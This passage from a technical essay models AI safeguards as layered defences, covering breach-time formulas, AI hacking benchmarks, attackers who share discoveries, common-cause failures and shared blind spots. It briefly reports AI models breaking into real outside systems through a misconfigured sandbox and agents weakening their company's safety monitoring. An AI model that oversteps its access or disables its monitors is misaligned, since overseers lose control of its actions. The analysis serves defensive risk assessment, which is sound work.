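If the rate starts at λ and doubles every D days, then

Λ(t) = (λD / ln 2) × (2^(t/D) − 1)

In the running example, if rates double every six months, Λ reaches 7.9 after a year instead of 3.65, and the probability of a breach within the year rises from 49.5% to 95.5%.

| Rates double every | Even chance of a breach by | Breach within 30 days | Breach within 365 days |
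|---|---|---|---|
| Never | day 367 | 0.027% | 49.5% |
| 12 months | day 279 | 0.030% | 77.0% |
| 8 months | day 251 | 0.031% | 88.2% |
| 6 months | day 230 | 0.033% | 95.5% |
| 4.7 months | day 211 | 0.035% | 99.0% |

The chance of a breach in the first month hardly changes, because the rates have had little time to grow. But the starting date now matters. If rates double every six months, an attacker who starts on the same four layers a year later faces rates four times as high and has a 4% chance of a breach within 30 days, about 120 times the chance for an attacker who started on the first day.

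The formula also covers rates that fall. If the company improves its layers so that the rates halve every six months, Λ never exceeds 2.63, and there is a 73% chance that the attacker never gets through.

The correction works for layers of unequal strength as long as all their rates grow by the same factor. If some rates grow faster than others, the correction fails and the order of the layers starts to matter. Suppose that three of the four rates double every six months and the fourth stays at 0.01 per day. If the steady layer comes first, the risk over the year is 90%, because it delays the attacker while the other three get weaker. If it comes last, the risk is 77%. A company that expects one layer to weaken more slowly than the others can therefore lower its risk by putting that layer last.

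### How fast hacking ability is growing

Hardly anyone measures the growth of breach rates directly, but several groups measure how quickly AI models are getting better at hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long hacking tasks take human experts, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models beat that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A Lyptus Research study, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, puts the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. The estimates rest on little data for long tasks, since AISI had only six that take an expert eight hours or more. Still,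 a six-month doubling time looks like a moderate assumption for hacking ability.

Progress can also come in jumps. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives its median time as 15.4 hours, against 42.6 hours for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If a new tool raised all four rates in the running example by a factor of 2.8, roughly the ratio of those two medians, on day 180 and nothing else changed, the risk over the year would be 91%, nearly as high as with steady doubling.

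The test's limits make it hard to derive a breach rate from the results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network, a configuration mistake gave the models a head start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that apply in public use. AISI also acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

Doubling attackers' ability may raise the breach rate by more or less than double. Da, Xu and Xu (2014), in *A New Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Security of Networked Systems*, separate how often attacks arrive from how strong they are. An attack compromises a computer when it is stronger than the defence. If, for illustration, attack strength follows an exponential distribution and its average doubles, a layer that used to miss one attack in ten now misses about one in three, roughly tripling its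 breach rate, while a layer that used to miss one in 10,000 now misses one in 100, a hundredfold increase. Under this assumption, better tools raise the breach rate by the largest factor in the strongest layers.

Other parts of an attack barely speed up. Lohn points out that phishing has to wait for a person to respond, that files move no faster than the network allows, and that attackers often go slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alarms. Growth is also uneven across targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware without planted flaws. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges but only from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and neither model solved any of the hardest. Hacking ability is most relevant to sandboxes and the security of model weights. It is less relevant to refusals, where OpenAI's figures showed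 that Astra missed far fewer requests it should have refused than Sol did.

Defenders get faster too. If resets initially happen every ten days, the mean time to a breach is 146,400 days. It halves to 73,200 days if the breach rate and the reset rate both double, but falls to 12,950 days if only the breach rate doubles. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of how quickly people exploit and patch software flaws. Exploits become four times as frequent when AI speeds up both sides fourfold, and 6.4 times as frequent when it speeds up only the attackers. It is unclear which case is closer to reality because, as *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes, there is no common measure of attackers' and defenders' speeds.

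Doubling λ every six months is therefore a reasonable test of a plan that does not improve its layers, but it is not a forecast. In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain and three allies warned that risk assumptions "can become outdated in months, not years", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). A company that estimates λ only at launch should expect the estimate to become outdated about as quickly.

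### Skill carried from one layer to the next

An attacker can also speed up by practising on the layers themselves. If the rate doubles with each layer passed, the four rates in the running example become 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 per day, and the mean time to a breach is

100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 = 187.5 days

instead of 400. The risk within 30 days rises from 0.027% to 0.93%, and within a year from 49.5% to 92%.

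The model can also handle this change. The rates depend on the layer and not on the date, so the hypoexponential formula for unequal layers still applies. But adding more layers now adds little time. A fifth would add about six days to the mean, and no number of layers could bring it above 200 days.

Skill carries over best between layers of the same kind. Someone who has found wording that gets past one classifier has probably learned something about getting past another, but not much about escaping from a sandbox. A company can therefore slow this learning by using different kinds of layers.

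*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that patient attackers build up knowledge of a field and learn from failed attempts in ways that hurried ones cannot. In February 2026, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* described AI agents that followed expert-designed workflows and did not accumulate experience, though it expected trained, adaptive agents to follow. By December, AISI was reporting that both Astra models had formed hypotheses about Zero Energy, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. This is learning within one attack, and it doesn't show that an agent gets faster by any particular factor at each layer. The doubling in the example is only an illustration.

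### When nobody knows how skilled the attacker is

The stage times can be dependent even if the attacker learns nothing. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and breach any layer at a rate of 0.019 per day, while the other half do so at 0.001 per day. Each attacker's rate stays constant, and the four stage times are independent for any given attacker.

The company doesn't know whether the attacker is skilled or unskilled. Before the attack starts, it should put the chance that a given layer will fail within 30 days of its stage beginning at 23%. Skilled attackers breach a layer that quickly 43% of the time, and unskilled ones 3% of the time. If the first layer fails within 30 days, the attacker is therefore 94% likely to be skilled, and the chance that the second layer also fails within 30 days rises to 41%. The chance rises because the first failure is evidence of the attacker's skill,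 not because it weakened the second layer.

The previous section used the same two rates but assigned them to the layers, each of which was independently weak or strong, and the probability of a breach within a year was 12%. When the rates depend on the attacker instead, that probability is 46%, and the 30-day risk rises from 0.022% to 0.14%. The risks are higher because a skilled attacker gets through all four layers quickly, whereas a mixture of weak and strong layers usually includes at least one strong layer that slows the attacker down.

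Da and colleagues model this kind of dependence with what they call a random environment. Attacks are independent once the environment is known, but because they all share it, one strong attack makes it more likely that the next will be strong too. The same method preserves part of the Erlang calculation, because one can calculate the breach probability separately for each level of skill and then average the results. Averaging the rates first gives the wrong answer. With an average rate of 0.01 per day, it puts the 30-day risk at 0.027%, a fifth of the true figure.

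### A thousand attackers

So far there has been one attacker. If n attackers work separately, each has to pass all the layers alone, and the probability that at least one of them has succeeded by time t is

1 − [1 − F(t)]ⁿ

In the running example, a single attacker has about a 1 in 3,800 chance of a breach within 30 days. With 1,000 separate attackers, the chance of at least one breach in that time is 23%. The median time to the first breach falls only about ninefold, from 367 days to 39.

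The early approximation explains why. While the risk of a breach is small, it is close to n(λt)ᵏ/k!, so halving the time to the first breach takes about 2ᵏ times as many attackers, or 16 times as many for four layers. The chance of a breach reaches 50% on day 19 with 16,000 attackers, or with the original 1,000 working twice as fast.

Now let the attackers share everything. They all work on the first layer, and as soon as one of them gets through, all of them move on to the second. Each layer then fails at the rate nλ, which is ten per day, and the mean time to a breach is

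k / (nλ) = 0.4 days

or just under ten hours. This is still an Erlang distribution, with a rate 1,000 times as high. If each discovery took ten days to reach the other attackers, the mean would be no more than about 30 days, and nearly all of that would be waiting for news. Anything that slows the spread of working methods is therefore valuable to the defender.

Resets also help much less when attackers share. For one attacker, resets every ten days raised the mean from 400 days to about 400 years. With 1,000 attackers who work separately and are reset independently, the first breach comes after about 170 days on average. If the 1,000 share, the same resets leave the mean at 0.4 days, because the attackers nearly always finish before the first reset. Raising the mean even to 146 days would take a reset every 14 minutes.

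Real attackers fall between these cases, and they may be less independent than the first case assumes. Today's worms and botnets typically all succeed or all fail against a given target, as Lohn points out, though AI could give each attack some originality.

There is good evidence that AI is increasing the number of capable attackers. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, retested hacking challenges that people had struggled with in an earlier study, even with eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. AI agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that showed no real knowledge of hacking. The challenges had no active defenders, so the result is better evidence of how many people can mount an attack than of how many would succeed.

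The developers of the strongest models can't keep such abilities to themselves for long either. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best models with downloadable weights were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with a closed model and roughly $1 to $46 with the two open ones, although the cheapest made less progress.

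Sperisen and colleagues also saw one AI model save time and money by using what a different model had already done to the target, without any agreement to share. If a system is only partly repaired after an attack, the next attacker can therefore build on the previous one's progress.

### Can a few more defences offset a million more attacks?

Lohn's paper, first published in 2025 and revised in 2026, gives more reason for hope. Its main result is that a small increase in the number of defences can make up for an exponential increase in the number of independent attacks.

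In the simplest version, every attack has to get past k defences at once, and each defence misses it with probability m. The chance that at least one of N attacks succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − mᵏ)ᴺ

When L is small, N is about L/mᵏ, so each extra defence multiplies the number of attacks the system can withstand by 1/m. In Lohn's example, ten defences that each miss 43% of attacks keep the chance of a breach at 0.1% against five attacks. Adding 17 more defences of the same quality would keep it there against five million attacks.

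In a second version, every defence can eventually be breached, but each delays the attacker for a time τ, during which the defender may discover and remove the attacker. If δ is the rate of discovery, an attack passes all k defences undiscovered with probability e^(−δτk). When δτ is 1, keeping the risk that at least one attack succeeds at 0.1% takes about 21 defences against a million attacks and about 35 against a trillion.

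These figures assume that every defence takes exactly the same time to beat. If the times are exponentially distributed, as in the Erlang model, the chance of passing one defence undiscovered is 1/(1 + δτ), or 50% instead of 37%. The numbers of defences needed then rise to 30 and 50. The same correction raised the number from 15 to 22 in Lohn's example with 100,000 attackers, covered in the discussion of repair. The trade-off is still exponential after the correction.

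Layered defence is much more fragile when attackers gain speed relative to the defender. If the time needed to beat each of the 21 defences with fixed delays is halved, while discovery stays as fast as before, the risk from a million attacks rises from under 0.1% to near certainty, and it takes 42 defences to bring it back down. Doubling the attackers' relative speed therefore doubles the number of defences needed, while a millionfold increase in attacks adds only a modest number. Lohn also finds that the result is more sensitive to relative speed than to a speed-up on both sides.

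Lohn allows for attackers who learn, but only from their own attempts. Lohn leaves out sharing between attackers, arguing that they would fear defenders listening in and fixing the holes. That is plausible for rival criminals on a public forum, but much less so for one organisation running thousands of copies of an AI agent, because the copies can share everything privately.

With full sharing, the trade-off is no longer exponential. In Lohn's example with 15 defences, each takes 20 attempts on average to beat, so a group that pools its discoveries needs about 300 attempts. A hundred thousand attackers could make that many almost at once. Seven extra defences, which were enough against separate attackers, would add only 140 attempts. In the running example, restoring the 400-day mean against 1,000 attackers who share discoveries would take 4,000 layers.

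The defender has one advantage against such a group, which Lohn's calculation also leaves out. If each attempt has a 5% chance of discovery, 300 attempts lead to about 15 discoveries, and a repair after any one of them shuts out every attacker relying on the same hole. If repairs were instant and complete, the group would almost never finish. The outcome depends on whether the defender can repair a layer before the attackers have used it to reach the next.

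### Fixed tests and attackers who respond

The rates in these calculations have to be estimated, and companies usually measure how well a safeguard works by testing it against a fixed set of attacks. The result is an average over the attacks the testers happened to include, but a real attacker chooses what to try next after seeing what failed.

The miss probability measured on a test set can differ from the one an attacker faces. Suppose the set contains 100 kinds of attack, and a layer always stops 99 of them but always misses the other. Its measured miss probability is 1%. An attacker who works through the same list finds the gap after about 50 attempts on average, and from then on the miss probability is 100%. If the company trains the layer to stop that attack too, the measured figure falls to zero, and the attacker needs a kind of attack that isn't on the list, which the measured figure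 doesn't cover.

The measured rate also depends on how hard the testers try. In its task-length measurements, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, so that it can compare models over time. It says this limit understates what the models can do. On its simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Thesis9 reports that AISI also wants the Zero Energy result read as "a floor, not a ceiling". An attacker with a larger budget than the testers may achieve a higher rate than any they recorded.

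A test can err in the other direction if the defence doesn't respond to the attack. Sperisen and colleagues argue that useful tests now need active defenders who can notice an attack and counter it, although such tests cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill. A good test for estimating λ lets both attackers and defenders respond.

Some critics of defence in depth doubt the value of measuring correlation, meaning how often two layers miss the same attacks. They argue that an intelligent adversary, by adapting its attacks, can cause joint failures that would never happen by chance. They are right that a low correlation on a fixed set of test attacks proves little. If two layers each miss 10% of the test attacks and none of the misses overlap, an attacker can still look for a new attack that beats both.

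Correlation between layers still matters, and the critics go too far in concluding that it doesn't. Take four layers and 10,000 kinds of attack, of which each layer misses 1,000. If the misses are independent, about one kind gets past all four layers, and an attacker trying different kinds at random needs about 5,000 attempts to find it. If all four layers miss the same 1,000 kinds, the attacker needs about ten. Suppose a clever attacker can narrow the search to the 100 most promising kinds. That attacker still needs about 50 attempts against the independent layers, but may well succeed on the first attempt against the identical ones. Narrowing the search therefore reduces the advantage of independent layers from a factor of 500 to a factor of about 50.

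An attacker who can tell which layer blocked each attempt may shorten the time to breach further by solving the layers one at a time. Four different layers must still be solved separately, but a method that defeats one of four identical layers defeats them all. In the running example, the mean time to breach is 400 days for different layers, provided that the skill gained on one doesn't carry over to the next, and 100 days for identical ones.

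## Common causes that defeat several layers at once

Four layers of different kinds can still fail together if one event disables them all. Safety engineers call such an event a common cause. The break-up of the bomber over Goldsboro was one. An attack that every layer misses is a separate problem, because no event links those failures. An attacker who is active during a common-cause event may need no skill to benefit from it.

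### The beta factor and the shared shock

The simplest model adds one number to the failure rate. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from common causes. It goes back to Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*. A layer's rate λ splits into two parts:

own rate = (1 − β)λ  shock rate = βλ

The own rate covers failures of that layer alone. The shock rate covers events that defeat every layer at the same moment.

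Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center, puts common-cause failures at about a tenth of all failures. *Common-Cause Failures in Physical AI* (2026) estimates this share, β, for AI-controlled machines whose makers advertise redundant safety systems, and puts it above 5% for most of the designs. The β estimates are informed guesses about exposure, not counts of failures, because they rest on public descriptions of the designs.

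The statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published a more general model in 1967. Take two layers with own rates λ₁ and λ₂ and a shared shock with the rate λ₁₂. The probability that the first layer survives past time s and the second past time t is

P(T₁ > s, T₂ > t) = e^(−λ₁s − λ₂t − λ₁₂ max(s, t))

Each layer must avoid its own failures up to its own time, and the shock must not occur before the later of the two times. The first layer's failure time on its own is still exponential, with rate λ₁ + λ₁₂. Testing each layer separately, however thoroughly, therefore can't show how much of its rate comes from the shock, and so gives a company no information about β.

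The two layers fail at the same moment with probability λ₁₂/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₁₂), which is also the correlation between their failure times. If each layer has a total failure rate of 0.01 per day and β is 5%, the correlation is 0.0005/0.0195, or 2.6%.

With more layers, the full model needs a separate shock rate for every possible group of them, which means seven rates for three layers and 15 for four. Apostolakis (1975), in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, applied shock models to reactor safety systems and doubted that anybody would ever have the data to estimate so many rates. That report instead uses a single shock that destroys everything, with a rate based mainly on engineering judgement.

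*Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* describes a compromise by the engineer W. E. Vesely. Shocks again arrive at a constant rate, but each component then fails independently with a fixed probability. If that probability is one half, only one shock in 16 defeats all four layers, and the others leave at least one layer for the attacker to breach.

### Four layers and a 5% shock

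Now let 5% of each layer's rate in the running example come from a shock that defeats all four. Each layer has an own rate of 0.0095 per day, and the shock arrives at 0.0005 per day, or once in 2,000 days on average. The shock acts as a route around the layers, so the formula for the theft of a model's weights applies again:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−βλt) × [1 − F₄(t)]

where F₄(t) is now the Erlang probability for four layers at the own rate.

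Within 30 days, the attacker has a 0.022% chance of working through all four layers, and the shock has a 1.49% chance of arriving. The combined risk of a breach is 1.51%, compared with 0.027% for independent layers. The correlation of 2.6% therefore raises the first month's risk more than fiftyfold, although each layer by itself is as strong as in the independent case. Over a year, the shock raises the risk only from 49.5% to 54.7%.

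Apostolakis explains the difference by comparing the rising hazard of a redundant system with the constant hazard of the shock. The shock is the more likely cause of failure until the accumulated hazards are equal, at about day 170 in the running example. Apostolakis expects operators will usually inspect and repair a system well before then. If so, common causes dominate for the system's whole working life.

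In an example from nuclear power, the engineer E. P. Epler considered reactor protection channels that each fail by chance once in ten years, suffer a common failure once in 100 years, and are tested every tenth of a year. Any one channel can shut the reactor down. Between two tests, the chance of a common failure is about one in 1,000. The chance that all the channels fail separately is one in 10,000 with two channels, one in a million with three and one in 100 million with four. An analyst who left out the common cause would underestimate the risk of a four-channel system by a factor of 100,000.

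The running example shows the same diminishing return.

| Layers, with a 5% shock | Breach within 30 days | Breach within 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9% | 97.4% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 72.8% |
| 4 | 1.51% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 1.49% | 39.0% |
| Any number | at least 1.49% | at least 16.7% |

For the first month, nearly all the benefit comes from the second and third layers. Jones gives the same rule of thumb for spacecraft and other machines: where common causes are significant, going beyond two or three identical units usually adds little.

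The mean time to a breach gives almost no hint of the problem. Apostolakis derives it for any redundant system. In the running example, the attacker passes all four layers before the shock with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%, and the mean is

(1 − 0.95⁴) / 0.0005 = 371 days

compared with 400 days without a shock. Someone who looked only at this figure would conclude that the shock costs the company a month. Apostolakis proposes ignoring common causes when they barely change the mean, which is a poor test for anyone who cares about early breaches.

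Repair makes even the mean time to breach sensitive to common causes. With resets every ten days, independent layers had a mean of 146,400 days, or about 400 years. Resets don't help against a shock that defeats every layer at once, because there is no partial progress to undo. With an average of 2,000 days between shocks, the mean can't exceed 2,000 days, and it is about 1,980, or less than five and a half years. A common cause would have to be much rarer than once in 400 years to be negligible in a well-repaired system, and few people could show that it was.

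### The limit for a single attempt

*SAGE* contains a version of the shock model for filters that all screen the same request. Suppose that a shared fault affects an attempt with a probability of at most γ (gamma). When there is no fault, the filters miss independently with probabilities m₁ to mₖ. The chance that every filter misses the attempt is then at most

γ + (1 − γ) × m₁m₂…mₖ

If a shared fault is present, which happens with probability γ, the proof assumes that every filter misses. If the fault is absent, the proof multiplies the filters' miss probabilities as usual. Adding a filter makes this product smaller but doesn't change γ, so no number of filters can push the bound below γ. A company that wants to guarantee at most one joint miss in 10,000 attempts first has to show that shared faults affect no more than one attempt in 10,000.

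For four filters that each miss 10% of attempts, a γ of 1% raises the bound from 0.01% to 1.01%, about a hundred times as high. Adding a fifth filter lowers it only to 1.001%. If the chance of a breach per attempt equals the bound and there are 100 attempts a day, the same γ cuts the mean time to a breach with four filters from 100 days to about one.

That last figure assumes that the fault affects attempts at random, but many real faults last for hours or days. Suppose instead that all the filters fail together for one day in every 100, at unpredictable times. The fault still affects 1% of attempts, but the attacker has to wait for a day when the filters fail, so the mean time to a breach is about 50 days. Converting γ into a rate per day therefore requires knowing how long the faults last. *SAGE* asks companies to estimate γ from attack exercises as part of the evidence for releasing a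 system.

### A fifth layer, stronger layers or a rarer shock

A company with the four layers and the 5% shock could add a fifth layer of the same quality, halve the rate at which each existing layer fails on its own, or halve the rate of the shock.

| Change | Mean time to breach | Breach within 30 days | Breach within 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 371 days | 1.51% | 54.7% |
| Fifth layer | 452 days | 1.49% | 39% |
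| Own rates halved | 660 days | 1.49% | 25% |
| Shock rate halved | 395 days | 0.77% | 50% |

Over the first month, only the last change, spending on the shock, is worth the money. Making every layer twice as strong reduces the 30-day risk by about a hundredth, because the attacker almost never gets through the layers that quickly. Over a year the order reverses, and the company that spent its money on the shock has the highest risk of the three, because most breaches come from an attacker who has worked through the layers.

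Halving the shock rate gives the lowest risk of the three options until about day 127 and the highest after about day 139. The best choice therefore depends on how long the safeguards have to hold before the company replaces the model or rebuilds its defences. A developer that replaces its model and safeguards every three months should start by reducing common causes. One that expects the same layers to protect a system for years should strengthen those layers first, unless common causes are easy to remove, as they sometimes are.

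Protecting a single layer from the shock may be better still. Suppose the shock defeats the first three layers but not the last, whose total rate stays at 0.01 per day. The attacker must still pass the last layer after the shock, and the 30-day risk falls from 1.51% to 0.23%, much lower than the risk with half as many shocks. Goldsboro ended in roughly this way, when a single switch held. Over a year the risk is still 52.5%, because the last layer delays the attacker by only 100 days on average.

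### Shared dependencies of AI safeguards

The layers around an AI model can depend on the same servers, the same configuration and the same few engineers. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) gives the example of a building whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all run on one power supply, so a power cut disables all of them.

A shared outage need not cause a breach, however. If the system refuses all requests whenever a filter fails to respond, the outage stops the service and the safeguards hold. If it lets requests through to avoid inconveniencing users, the outage is a shock that defeats all the affected filters at once. The rate of shocks from the same fault can therefore be zero or high, depending on a setting that somebody chose for commercial reasons.

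Operators' mistakes are harder to contain because they can change the conditions that several layers rely on. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that models had broken into real outside systems during tests, after a misconfiguration connected a supposedly simulated environment to the internet. The error opened the sandbox and also made the models' instructions false, because the models had been told that nothing around them was real. A model's own caution is a weaker layer when the model has been misinformed about what it can damage.

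In such cases, it helps to split the rate of a shock as Apostolakis does, into the rate of dangerous events multiplied by the chance that an event is severe enough to defeat every component. If an engineering team makes one careless change a month, and each has a 1.5% chance of disabling all the layers, the shock rate is about 0.0005 per day, as in the running example. The company can halve that rate by making half as many mistakes or by separating the layers so that each mistake is half as likely to disable them all. For reactors, Apostolakis thought engineers could reduce the second factor most, since nobody can prevent earthquakes. The first factor is easier to estimate, because small mistakes happen often enough to count.

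A stolen administrator's password is more dangerous than a mistake that affects the same layers, because the thief can choose when to use it and look for the accounts whose owners control the most layers. A single theft defeats fewer layers if different people control the classifiers, the account monitoring and the sandbox. Dividing control this way takes little work compared with building a new classifier, but it makes changes slower.

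An AI system may also be able to alter its own safeguards. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. In such a case, one failure can lead to the others without any outside event, because an agent that has escaped one restriction can use its new freedom to remove the rest.

When layers are in sequence, only the layer under attack can fail. If each failure has a 5% chance of also disabling every layer behind it, the breach probability at every date is the same as with a 5% shock. But 5% may be far too low for an agent that has permission to edit its own monitor's settings. If that chance were 50%, the 30-day risk would be 13.9%, more than half the risk with only one layer. Monitoring adds the most protection when it runs where the agent has no permission to change anything.

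### When another safeguard adds a common cause

Adding a layer can create a common cause of failure. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) makes this argument about proposals after the September 2001 attacks to station more guards at American nuclear sites. Each extra guard might stop an intruder, but might also help one get in.

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's comparison with aircraft engines. A second engine keeps the plane flying if the first one stops, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy the other. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the remaining engines. If each engine had, for illustration, a 1% chance of failing on a flight, the chance of losing the aircraft would be 1% with one engine, 0.80% with two, 1.20% with three and 1.59% with four, so two engines would be safest.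 Sagan reports that Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more.

More engines mean a greater chance of a fire because all of them run throughout the flight. Similarly, a safeguard that needs wide access to do its work gives attackers a new target. If an attacker gains control of a monitoring tool that can read every conversation and change every setting, they may not need to pass the other layers.

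In the running example with the shock, a fifth layer lowers the 30-day risk by only 0.02 percentage points. If that layer also introduced a new way to defeat every layer at once, the company would be worse off over the first month unless such an event happened less than once in about 400 years on average. Over a full year, the fifth layer lowers the risk by much more, and the break-even rate is once in about 1,230 days.

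Sagan also argues that guards who know they have colleagues may become less watchful, each expecting somebody else to notice an intruder. Mechanical parts don't have this problem, so engineers' formulas leave it out. His last argument is that organisations may respond to extra safety by taking more risks. He cites research in which child-proof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings, because parents stopped putting the bottles away.

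Sagan's main example of such overconfidence is the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Two rubber rings sealed the joint that failed, and engineers regarded the second as a backup for the first. The night before the launch, four managers at the manufacturer stopped supporting a delay after an official reminded them of the second ring. Others have blamed political pressure to launch, or a culture in which staff followed the rules for accepting risk too faithfully. Whichever explanation is right, the managers treated the second ring as independent of the first, although the cold had made both less resilient.

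OscarD adds that complexity is itself a drawback. More layers make it harder for anyone to think about the whole defence at once, and the interactions between them give an attacker more to exploit. A reader who works with safety engineering objected that engineers never choose between one good barrier and several leaky ones, since they want more than one barrier however good the first is. OscarD replied that budgets are limited, so money spent on a new layer can't be used to strengthen an old one. The table of improvements supports this for a one-year horizon, over which strengthening the existing layers helps more than adding another.

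### What linked layers are still worth

Sagan's argument shows that redundancy can backfire, but not how often it does. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had public data on the strength of any of the three effects, and that the conclusion depends heavily on how one models them. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Protection peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. Protection then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly. With a 5% reduction, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards.

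Bunn also points out that a larger force can survive a traitor. One traitor among five guards may decide a fight against three attackers, but one among 20 probably won't. More staff also make it possible to require two people for any critical action, as nuclear weapons handlers do. If an AI company applied the same rule to switching off its safeguards, one mistake or stolen password would no longer be enough to disable several layers. Extra staff can therefore lower the rate of shocks that defeat several layers at once, which Sagan feared they would raise.

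Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested Sagan's claims with a computer simulation of a guard force. Insider threats made the system backfire, and shirking made it less efficient and worsened the insider problem. Overconfidence alone did not cause a backfire, but it brought the system closer to one. The insider result follows largely from the model's assumption that the ability to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows. That result supports hiring supervisors along with guards at least as much as hiring fewer guards.

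Bunn and OscarD both value layers for more than their chance of stopping an attack. A layer that is bound to fail can still delay the attacker, raise the cost of the attack and warn the defender. Suppose the shock in the running example is a stolen password, and the thief still needs a day on average to get past each of the four layers. If, at any point, the company needs another day on average to notice the theft, and then cancels the password and repairs the damage, the thief gets past all four layers first one time in 16. The 30-day risk falls from 1.51% to about 0.1%, even though the password opens every layer.

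The benefit disappears if the layers fail at the same time. *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, by Wyman and Johnson, distinguished simultaneous failures from staggered ones when reactors began to use digital controls. Common-mode hardware failures are often spread out over time, which helped older systems cope, but identical software in identical systems can fail everywhere at once. A company that runs copies of one classifier at several points in its defences runs the same risk, and an alarm that depends on the same software may never go off.

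## Blind spots that every layer shares

Giving each layer its own servers, passwords and engineers removes those common causes of failure, but the layers can still fail together if they share a blind spot. Some attacks are hard for almost any safeguard to recognise, and such an attack may get past four layers even if four teams built them independently.

Software engineers worked out the theory in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system takes the majority's answer. Its advocates hoped that the teams would make different mistakes.

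### Why separate teams fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs written separately don't necessarily fail independently. It considers a large population of programmers who might have written each version, and defines θ(x) as the proportion whose program would fail on input x. For safeguards, x is an attack and θ(x) is its difficulty, which is the chance that a layer picked at random from all those that competent teams might have built would miss it.

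Now pick k layers separately. They miss any given attack independently, so the chance that all of them miss it is θ(x)ᵏ. But attacks differ in difficulty, and the chance that all k layers miss a random attack is the average of this power:

P(all k miss) = E[θᵏ]

The usual calculation takes the average difficulty first and then raises it to the power k, which gives (E[θ])ᵏ. For two layers the difference between the two is

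E[θ²] − (E[θ])² = variance of θ

Because variance is never negative, multiplying the average miss probabilities never overestimates the joint risk. The product is correct only if every attack is equally difficult.

Suppose a layer misses 1% of the attacks in a group that makes up 90% of all attacks, and 91% of the rest. Its overall miss probability is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91, or 10%. If four layers share this blind spot and their misses are otherwise independent, the probability that all four miss an attack is 0.9 × 0.01⁴ + 0.1 × 0.91⁴, or 6.9%. If their misses were fully independent, it would be 0.1⁴, or 0.01%.

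| Layers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with one hard kind in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 6.9% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 3.9% |

Suppose 10% of attacks are of a kind that every layer finds hard to catch. Each layer misses 91% of these and 1% of the rest, independently within each kind, so it misses 10% of attacks overall. If misses were independent across all attacks, four layers would let through 0.01%. But an attack that gets past the first layer is 91% likely to be of the hard kind, so the second layer will probably miss it too. At 100 random attempts a day, this cuts the mean time to a breach from 100 days to three and a half hours, and it would take 74 layers to bring the breach rate down to 0.01%. An attacker who has noticed which kind is hard, and tries nothing else, gets through four layers 69% of the time.

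Smaller variation in difficulty also matters. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, every programmer handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, and even the hardest inputs make only one programmer in ten fail. Taking the majority answer of five versions then cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold. If failures were independent, it would cut the rate more than 100,000-fold. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty and made up these figures, but the example shows that rare failures are not necessarily independent.

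### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program separately from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million simulated cases, with a reference program supplying the right answers.

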